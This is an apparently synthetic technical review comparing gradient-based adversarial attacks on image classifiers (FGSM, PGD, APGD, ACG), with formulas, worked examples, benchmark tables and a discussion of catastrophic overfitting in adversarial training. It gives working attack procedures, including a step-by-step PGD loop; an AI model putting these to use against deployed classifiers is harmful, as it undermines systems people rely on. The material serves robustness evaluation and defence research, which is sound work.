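# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks: FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Auto Conjugate Gradient compared

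## The problem these attacks solve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier no longer classifies it correctly. For image classifiers, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A gradient-based adversarial attack is an algorithm that uses the classifier's derivatives to search for such inputs. This report compares four of these attacks: the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), Auto-PGD (APGD) and the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG). All four address the same optimisation problem but search the space of possible inputs in different ways.

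Researchers mostly use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, though security is another reason to run them. Random testing is a poor way to measure robustness because it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures deliberately. All four attacks are white-box, meaning that they can read the model's outputs and gradients. A real adversary may have less access, but the assumption suits a measurement because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less.

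### The constrained maximisation

An image is represented as a list x_orig of m numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, m is 3,072. The classifier g turns this list into K raw scores, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The correct class is denoted c.

The attack also needs a loss L, a function of the logits and c that tends to grow as the classifier gets closer to an error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then state the problem as follows:

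maximise L(g(x), c) over all x in [0, 1]^m such that d(x_orig, x) ≤ ε

Here d is a distance between images and ε is the largest distance allowed. The feasible region is the set of inputs that have valid pixel values and are within distance ε of the original. The attack succeeds on this image if it reaches a point in the feasible region where some class other than c has the highest logit.

An attack aims to make the prediction wrong, but whether it is wrong stays constant as x changes, except at the point where the prediction flips, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Attacks therefore follow the gradient of a loss instead. Several losses can be used, and the choice affects how often an attack succeeds.

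The slope in question is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attack holds the network's weights fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the m pixel values, and changes those values to raise the loss. Training instead holds the images fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, and changes them to lower it. The attack's gradient is a list of m numbers, one for each pixel value. If the number for one pixel value is 2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. This is approximate because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point, so after a larger step the attack may need a new gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure used to compute the training gradient, also computes this one efficiently.

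### Distance and projection

Most papers on these attacks use one of two distances between images. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three pixel values change by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, the l∞ distance is 0.03 and the l2 distance is about 0.037.

The two distances allow quite different changes to an image. An l∞ limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values of a small colour image to change by 8/255 at once, which gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. An l2 limit of 0.5 rules out that change but allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255, if no other value changes. An ε therefore means little unless the distance is specified. The comparisons of the four attacks mostly use l∞.

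Following the gradient will eventually carry an attack out of the feasible region. Projection then moves the point to the nearest point inside. Under an l∞ limit, the feasible region is a box. Each pixel value has its own lower and upper limits, independent of the others, so projection clips each value to its own range. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lower limit is the larger of 0 and the original value minus ε, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1 and the original value plus ε.

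The table below shows the clip applied to three pixel values with ε = 8/255. All numbers are in units of 1/255, so 255 is full brightness.

| Original value | Allowed range | After an attack step | After the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 131 | 128 |
| 4 | 0 to 12 | −3 | 0 |
| 250 | 242 to 255 | 246 | 246 |

The first value had moved more than 8/255 from its original. The second was within 8/255 of its original but was below 0, the value for black and the lowest a valid image can contain. The third was inside its allowed range, so the clip did not change it.

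For an l2 limit, the feasible region is a ball of radius ε around the original, cut off where pixel values would leave the range from 0 to 1. If a point lands outside the ball, the attack moves it straight back towards the original until the distance equals ε. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards can only bring the point closer to the original, so it stays within the limit.

### Local maxima and upper bounds

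The loss of a neural network is nonconvex and nonconcave, so it can have several local maxima over the feasible region. An attack that climbs from one starting point reaches whichever local maximum lies uphill, which may not be the highest.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The local maxima they found were about as far apart as random points in the feasible region, yet their loss values were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. They also granted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, which the experiment would miss if no run reached them.

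For small networks, it is possible to check whether an adversarial example exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses this question as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists. The paper applies this method to classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compares the results with PGD's. The table covers four networks of the same design, each tested at a different l∞ limit, and gives the share of test images for which each method found no adversarial example.

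| l∞ limit ε | Left standing by PGD | Truly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD was nearly exact at the smallest limit, but at the largest it missed adversarial examples for almost one image in ten. More restarts or better settings might have found some of them, but no one could have known from the PGD results alone how many it had missed.

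Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact share is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that exact methods do not scale to large enough models. Other methods prove a lower bound on robustness, but the bound is often far below the true value. Attacks therefore remain the main tool for the networks people want to test.

A single adversarial example proves that a classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the share where the classifier is robust. This bound can be much too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a case in which the bound from PGD for an MNIST classifier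 was over 22% higher than the bound from an attack that uses no gradients.

This also makes it possible to rank attacks without knowing a model's true robust accuracy. An attack that stays inside the feasible region can never make a model look less robust than it is. So if two such attacks are run on the same model and images, the one that leaves fewer images correctly classified gives the more accurate estimate.

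### Robust accuracy, success rate and cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Papers also use the term for the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. A stronger attack leaves a lower share, but the result is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The ACG paper, *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), instead reports the attack success rate (ASR), which is 100% minus robust accuracy. For example, ACG has an ASR of 35.03% on the large network WideResNet-106-16, so the network's robust accuracy is 64.97%.

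ACG's 3,503 "successes" include images that the model already got wrong without an attack, so ACG did not fool the model on 35% of images. Croce and colleagues report a clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) of 88.50%, which means the model misclassifies 1,150 of the 10,000 test images before any attack. ACG therefore turned 2,353 correct answers into wrong ones. No other reading fits the figures, because if all 3,503 images had been classified correctly beforehand, robust accuracy would be 53.47%, more than eleven percentage points below the lowest value that the RobustBench leaderboard listed for this model. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also defines robust accuracy as one minus ASR, and notes that it equals clean accuracy when ε is zero.

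The convention is harmless when comparing two attacks on one model, because both totals include the same 1,150 images. But it can make comparisons across models misleading, since a model with poor clean accuracy will have a high ASR under any attack.

A number of this kind also depends on how much computation the attack may use, which is usually counted in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Each iteration of APGD uses one of each. The iteration budget is the number of gradient evaluations an attack may use on an input, and part of it can go to restarts, which are fresh runs from other starting points in the feasible region. Restarts are the simplest way to deal with local maxima. An image counts as broken if any of the runs breaks it. Yamamura and colleagues allowed 100 iterations per run and five runs per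 image, starting the first at the centre of the feasible region and the other four at random points. (The "5 restarts" in their tables include the first run.) For 10,000 images, that is up to ten million passes.

Comparing attacks by iteration count alone can be unfair, because some use more than two passes per iteration. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of two other attacks that differentiate two logits separately, using two backward passes where one would be enough. Their benchmark caps the total at 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step.

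### Datasets, usual limits and the four attacks

Most tests use three sets of images. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes. The usual perturbation limit on the two CIFAR sets is 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2, and on ImageNet it is 4/255 for l∞. Yamamura and colleagues used these l∞ limits, with 10,000 test images from each CIFAR set and 5,000 from ImageNet.

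The limits are meant to keep the true class the same everywhere in the feasible region. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors then spot the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on small images carry over poorly to larger ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this type match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems enough to justify using the limits to compare attacks, since the comparison mainly needs every attack to face the same limit. It is weaker support for claims about how safe a deployed system is.

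Many of the models in these tests come from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a nested problem, with the attack's maximisation over inputs inside the usual minimisation over weights. Researchers therefore use the same attacks to build robust models and to test them.

| Attack | Year | Authors | Iterations in one run |
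|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | 1 |
| PGD | 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | set by the user |
| APGD | 2020 | Croce and Hein | set by the user, often 100 |
| ACG | 2022 | Yamamura and colleagues | 100 in the authors' tests |

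## The Fast Gradient Sign Method: one step

FGSM is the oldest and cheapest of the four attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues defined it with a one-line formula:

x′ = x_orig + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the loss gradient at the original image. The sign function replaces positive components of the gradient with +1, negative components with −1 and zero components with 0. FGSM therefore moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient component by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the gradient components for three pixel values are 2, −0.003 and 0.4, an ε of 8/255 gives changes of +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255. Implementations then clip the result to valid pixel values.

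The attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image, and ε is its only setting. It discards the sizes of the gradient components, so the second pixel value in the example changes as much as the first, even though it barely affects the loss. The l∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

### Why the sign is the best step for a linear loss

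Suppose that the loss is exactly linear in the pixel values, with a weight w_i for each one. Adding a change δ_i to each pixel value then gives

L(x_orig + δ) = L(x_orig) + w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_mδ_m

Under an l∞ limit, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others, so an attacker can maximise each term w_iδ_i separately. The best choice is δ_i = ε if w_i is positive and −ε if it is negative, and the term then contributes ε|w_i|. The best change is therefore ε · sign(w), which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the |w_i|. Even a pixel value with a tiny weight should change by the full ε, because this doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An l2 limit constrains the combined size of all the changes, so the best change is proportional to the gradient itself.

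For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the sum has 3,072 terms. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, each term adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but together they add about 0.96. Choosing the signs at random also moves every pixel value by 8/255, so the altered image is just as far from the original in both l∞ and l2 distance. However, about half the terms are then negative and mostly cancel the positive ones. The total is zero on average and typically about 0.017 in size, which is smaller than 0.96 by a factor of √3072, or about 55.

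If the linear function is a wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, and it starts at −0.5, the sign step raises it to about 0.46, so the prediction flips. Random noise of the same size leaves it close to −0.5.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples, which researchers had earlier attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. For n inputs with average weight size m, the sign step changes a linear score by εmn. The l∞ size of the step stays at ε as n grows, but its effect on the score increases. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so changes that are individually negligible can add up to a wrong answer.

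The effect grows in proportion to n only if the weights keep the same average size as inputs are added. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect grows as √n. The effect of random signs then stays constant, so the gap between a chosen direction and a random one remains. That gap is a factor of at most √n, and it is smaller when the weights differ in magnitude.

The argument applies to neural networks only if they behave roughly linearly near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they would, because designers choose nearly linear components partly to make networks easy to train. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs either zero or its input unchanged. When the researchers increased ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image, their network's ten logits changed in visibly straight segments, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε.

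For logistic regression, which passes a single linear score through a fixed curve, FGSM finds the exact maximum. The loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the best direction in which to change each input value is the same everywhere. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) attacked logistic regression with both FGSM and PGD and measured AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The average AUC fell from 0.9040 to 0.8643, 0.8156 and 0.7580 as ε rose from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. The figures for the two attacks agreed to four decimal places because PGD's extra steps could not improve on the maximum that FGSM had already found.

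### The results of 2014

The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for undefended models. Confidence is the average probability that a model gave to its wrong answers. Maxout networks are built from units that output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
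| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. An ε of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10, though people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to compare with current values because the researchers had rescaled those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

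A control experiment supports the claim that a perturbation's direction matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, which lowered its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel value instead left the error rate at 86.2%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so training on it does little to help the network resist FGSM.

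However, the 17.9% error rate was measured against the same attack used in training. It does not measure how well the network would withstand a better search of the same feasible region.

### Where one gradient is not enough

FGSM measures the slope at the original image and then moves the full distance ε as though the slope were the same all the way. If the loss is curved, this step can overshoot and lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ changes the loss by 2δ − 100δ². The slope at the start is 2, so with ε = 8/255, FGSM adds about 0.031 to the pixel value. A linear loss would rise by about 0.063, but the actual loss falls by about 0.036, which makes the image easier to classify correctly. A change of only 0.01 would have raised the loss by 0.01.

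Real networks are not linear over these distances. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM examples lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. It concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong. The finding shows that no single linear region contains both points, but the slopes can remain similar across the many regions between them. FGSM would even find the exact maximum of a curved loss if no component of the gradient changed sign anywhere in the feasible set.

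Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) propose a more useful measure in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the l∞ limit. Averaged over images, this "gradient alignment" is 1 if the loss is linear across the region and near 0 if the gradients are almost unrelated. It shows when FGSM is reliable, and they used it to study a failure that makes FGSM's weakness unusually visible.

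### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images, so a cheap attack saves a great deal of time. The risk is that the model learns to defeat that attack alone. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden collapse during FGSM training, in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero. (PGD takes many small sign steps and computes a new gradient at each.)

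They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with a PGD attack of 50 iterations and 10 restarts. "Random start" means that the training attack took its one step from a random point in the feasible region.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 minutes |
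| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples were too uniform. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range (apart from clipping), so training never includes smaller changes. A step of 16/255 is long enough to cross the whole range, so it has the same effect from any starting point, and the run that used it also collapsed.

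Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel value to the edge of its range. The network reached a robust accuracy of 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety cannot be what matters. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a smaller change. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 should then work about as well, and it reached 45.35% against 45.60% for the random start, both with early stopping.

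They also tracked a collapse during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone testing only with FGSM would have concluded that the network's robustness had doubled. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Before the collapse, the average loss reached by PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss reached by FGSM, so a single step was almost as good as many. Afterwards, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the feasible region.

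A random start delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the workable range of ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but training failed completely at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

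*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that even before the collapse, the loss on a few training images falls after the FGSM step, as in the one-pixel example above. This suggests that the loss is already curving while the network still appears robust.

Training does not repair the damage because the training loss hardly changes as robustness disappears, so minimizing it barely pushes the weights back. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with their running average. Over one of these intervals, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46%. When Pan moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the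 collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, although 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight percentage points below its best value. He combined this with a modified single-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Robust accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49%. One run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

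The evidence for the reset itself is weak. It triggered in only one of the four runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

### What FGSM is used for now

FGSM remains an active research subject in adversarial training. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast adversarial training methods under identical conditions, many of them variants of FGSM training. *SORA* (2026) groups the proposed remedies for catastrophic overfitting by approach, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training.

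FGSM is mostly used as a baseline that takes little compute. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and for simple benchmarks such as MNIST because it is quick and easy to interpret. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) includes it among seven attacks for testing a detector of altered images, where it adds variety to the test set and its weakness matters less.

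*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM in a riskier way, as the main gradient-based test in a task where AI agents audit clinical models. The paper also trains its "hardened" models on FGSM examples, and they resist FGSM better than the undefended ones. Catastrophic overfitting would produce the same result, so this test alone cannot show that the hardening worked. The paper does treat resistance to FGSM as only part of a model's security, and its overall score has other components.

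Researchers who want an accurate estimate of robustness generally use a stronger attack than FGSM. Durgule (2026) notes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that FGSM underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability, and measures robustness with 20-step PGD. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call FGSM the foundation of gradient-based attacks, but leave it out when they compare their new attack with PGD, APGD and other iterative methods.

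## Projected Gradient Descent: many small steps

PGD replaces FGSM's one long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each of them. Under an l∞ limit, a single step is

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

Here x is the current altered image, α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the feasible region. A full run works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point in the feasible region, either the original image or a random point near it.
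2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α, upwards where its gradient component is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Clip each pixel value to its allowed range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the iteration budget runs out.

A run with one step of size ε from the original image is FGSM. A run of 20 steps costs 20 times as much.

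The attack increases the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which fits the usual textbook convention of minimising functions. The textbook method moves along the gradient, but they preferred to use its sign because the step size is easier to choose when a pixel value moves by α however steep or flat the loss is. Under an l2 limit, attacks usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length instead.

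The one-pixel example from the previous section shows what the extra gradients buy. Changing the pixel value by δ changed the loss by 2δ − 100δ², and FGSM overshot the peak so badly that the loss fell by 0.036. PGD with α = 2/255 does this:

| Steps taken | Change δ | Slope there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 0.43 | +0.0095 |
| 2 | 4/255 | −1.14 | +0.0068 |
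| 3 | 2/255 | 0.43 | +0.0095 |

After the second step the slope is negative, so PGD turns back. It gets within 5% of the highest possible rise of 0.01 but never reaches it. Every later step moves between the same two points, so an implementation that returns the last point does better with an odd number of steps than with an even one.

### The Basic Iterative Method and the random start

Kurakin and colleagues published nearly the same loop a year before Mądry's group, under the name Basic Iterative Method (BIM). It always starts at the original image. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they set α to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule of thumb to let a pixel value reach the edge of its allowed range without requiring too much computation.

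They compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but raising ε to 32 made little further difference. BIM was the stronger attack for ε below 48 and stopped improving after that. Accuracy under FGSM kept falling towards zero at ε = 128, but by then the changes had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so this hardly counts as a better attack.

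Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point drawn uniformly from the l∞ box around the image, so restarting the attack may lead to a different local maximum. Restarting BIM doesn't help on an ordinary network because it gives the same result every time. For adversarial training, they saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

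The names BIM and PGD don't reliably indicate which version a paper used. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives Iterative FGSM and I-FGSM as other names for BIM. The CleverHans library offers BIM and PGD as separate attacks, but its PGD has a switch that turns the random start on or off, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Croce and Hein credit the "PGD-attack" to both groups and allow either starting point. A robust accuracy "under PGD" therefore means little without the starting point, step size, number of steps and number of restarts.

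### How far the steps can reach

The step size and the number of steps limit how far a pixel value can move. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and seven steps. Four such steps move a pixel value from the centre of its range to the edge. Crossing the whole range of 16/255 takes eight steps, so seven fall short by 2/255.

The shortfall affects only pixel values that start within 2/255 of one edge and need to finish at the other. With a uniform random start, that is one value in eight, and these values miss the edge by 1/255 on average. If the loss were linear with equal weights, the attack would lose only about 1.6% of the possible rise. This estimate ignores values near black or white, whose ranges are narrower. Seven steps are therefore nearly enough for a linear loss. A curved loss needs more steps because pixel values may have to reverse direction.

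### FGSM and PGD on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues trained one large network design in three ways and attacked each version on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each version still classified correctly. "FGSM, random start" makes a small random change to the image before the FGSM step.

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
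|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM, random start | 25.1% | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

For the PGD-trained network, FGSM overstates robust accuracy by at least 10.3 percentage points, since 20 steps of PGD leave 1,030 fewer images correctly classified than FGSM does. Going from 7 to 20 steps accounts for 4.2 of those points. The extra distance that 20 steps can cover probably explains little of that 4.2-point difference, because stopping at seven steps weakens the attack only slightly when the loss function is linear. The rest would come from following a curved loss surface for longer.

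The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but PGD made it misclassify every image. The same thing happens in catastrophic overfitting, though Mądry and colleagues called it label leaking.

A random start made FGSM stronger against the ordinary network but weaker against the PGD-trained one. This may be because the PGD-trained network's loss is closer to linear. The gradient at the original image would then already give a good direction for the step, and the random change would only use up part of the allowed perturbation.

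### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses gradients but no higher derivatives. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "universal" among such attacks, meaning that a network that withstands PGD will withstand the others too. Their main evidence was that PGD reached similar final losses from 100,000 random starts per image. They used five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. They showed the final losses in histograms but did not quantify the spread. The losses were closely bunched for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though much lower for the PGD-trained ones.

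The runs found more than one peak in the loss. The changes two runs made to an image were typically at right angles to each other, and the loss dipped along the straight line between their end points, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues compare this standard of robustness with cryptography, where a code only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

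The experiment is good evidence about which maxima PGD finds, but weaker evidence about which maxima exist. If PGD reached a maximum from only one start in a million, 100,000 runs would miss it about nine times out of ten. Such rare maxima are easy to imagine in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A box that spans 99% of every pixel value's range fills only about four parts in 100 trillion of the feasible region, because its share of the volume is 0.99 raised to the power 3,072. All the runs also used the same loss and the same kind of step, so they could all miss maxima that a different first-order attack would find.

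Inputs with similar losses can also differ in whether the model classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 regardless of how the remaining 0.6 is divided. The model is right if the other nine classes share it equally, but wrong if one of them has 0.5.

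Their own results for a PGD-trained MNIST network show that restarts mattered. The table gives its robust accuracy.

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 steps each made the network misclassify 280 more of the 10,000 test images than a single run did. For those images, the attack's success depended on the starting point, even if the losses from different runs were close together.

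Later tests of the claim by Croce and Hein gave mixed results. On a publicly available CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, they ran PGD five times per image for 100 steps each and got a robust accuracy of 44.83%. The four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it only to 44.04%, so PGD had missed very little. On the group's MNIST network, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered robust accuracy to 88.56%, while the best of six versions of PGD lowered it only to 90.29%. The feasible region therefore held adversarial examples that PGD could not find, which is consistent with the conjecture because it covers only first-order attacks. Tjeng and colleagues had already shown the same thing with exact checks of small MNIST networks. For some other defences, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, often because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients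 mislead the attack.

Papers that use PGD sometimes state the claim more firmly than its originators did. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, write that Mądry and colleagues "demonstrated" that PGD is universal. They attacked two models that answer questions about images, and one set of results suggests that PGD was far from the worst case. Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8% of 500 questions correctly with clean images, 32.4% with ε = 4/255 and 37.4% with ε = 128/255. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise with ε. If both runs used the same questions, as the identical clean score suggests, PGD at the larger limit missed changes that would have done more damage. Fox and colleagues count the model's small losses at large ε in its favour, but a weak attack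 would produce the same numbers.

### Runs that look alike

The course of a run might be more informative than its final loss. Durgule tested this idea in August 2026 by recording every step of PGD runs. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and three versions of a network with two convolutional layers. One version was trained normally, and the other two were trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 respectively. All the attacks took 20 steps of size ε/4 from a random start.

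For each version, Durgule recorded one run on each of 3,000 images that the network classified correctly without an attack. At each step, Durgule measured the loss and the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, and checked whether the prediction had flipped. The robust accuracies come from a separate test with three restarts on all 10,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
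|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss curves of the two PGD-trained versions had nearly the same shape and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. The study found that the step at which a prediction first flips distinguished the models better. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step, the version trained at ε = 0.1 failed at scattered steps, and the version trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

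This comparison has a serious flaw, because the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and the 60-point gap comes from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two versions had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so their similar curves matched similar results. The claim about the flipping step looks overstated for the same reason. Dividing robust by clean accuracy suggests that the attacks at ε = 0.1 failed on about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images, so in both versions most images should have stayed correctly classified for the whole run.

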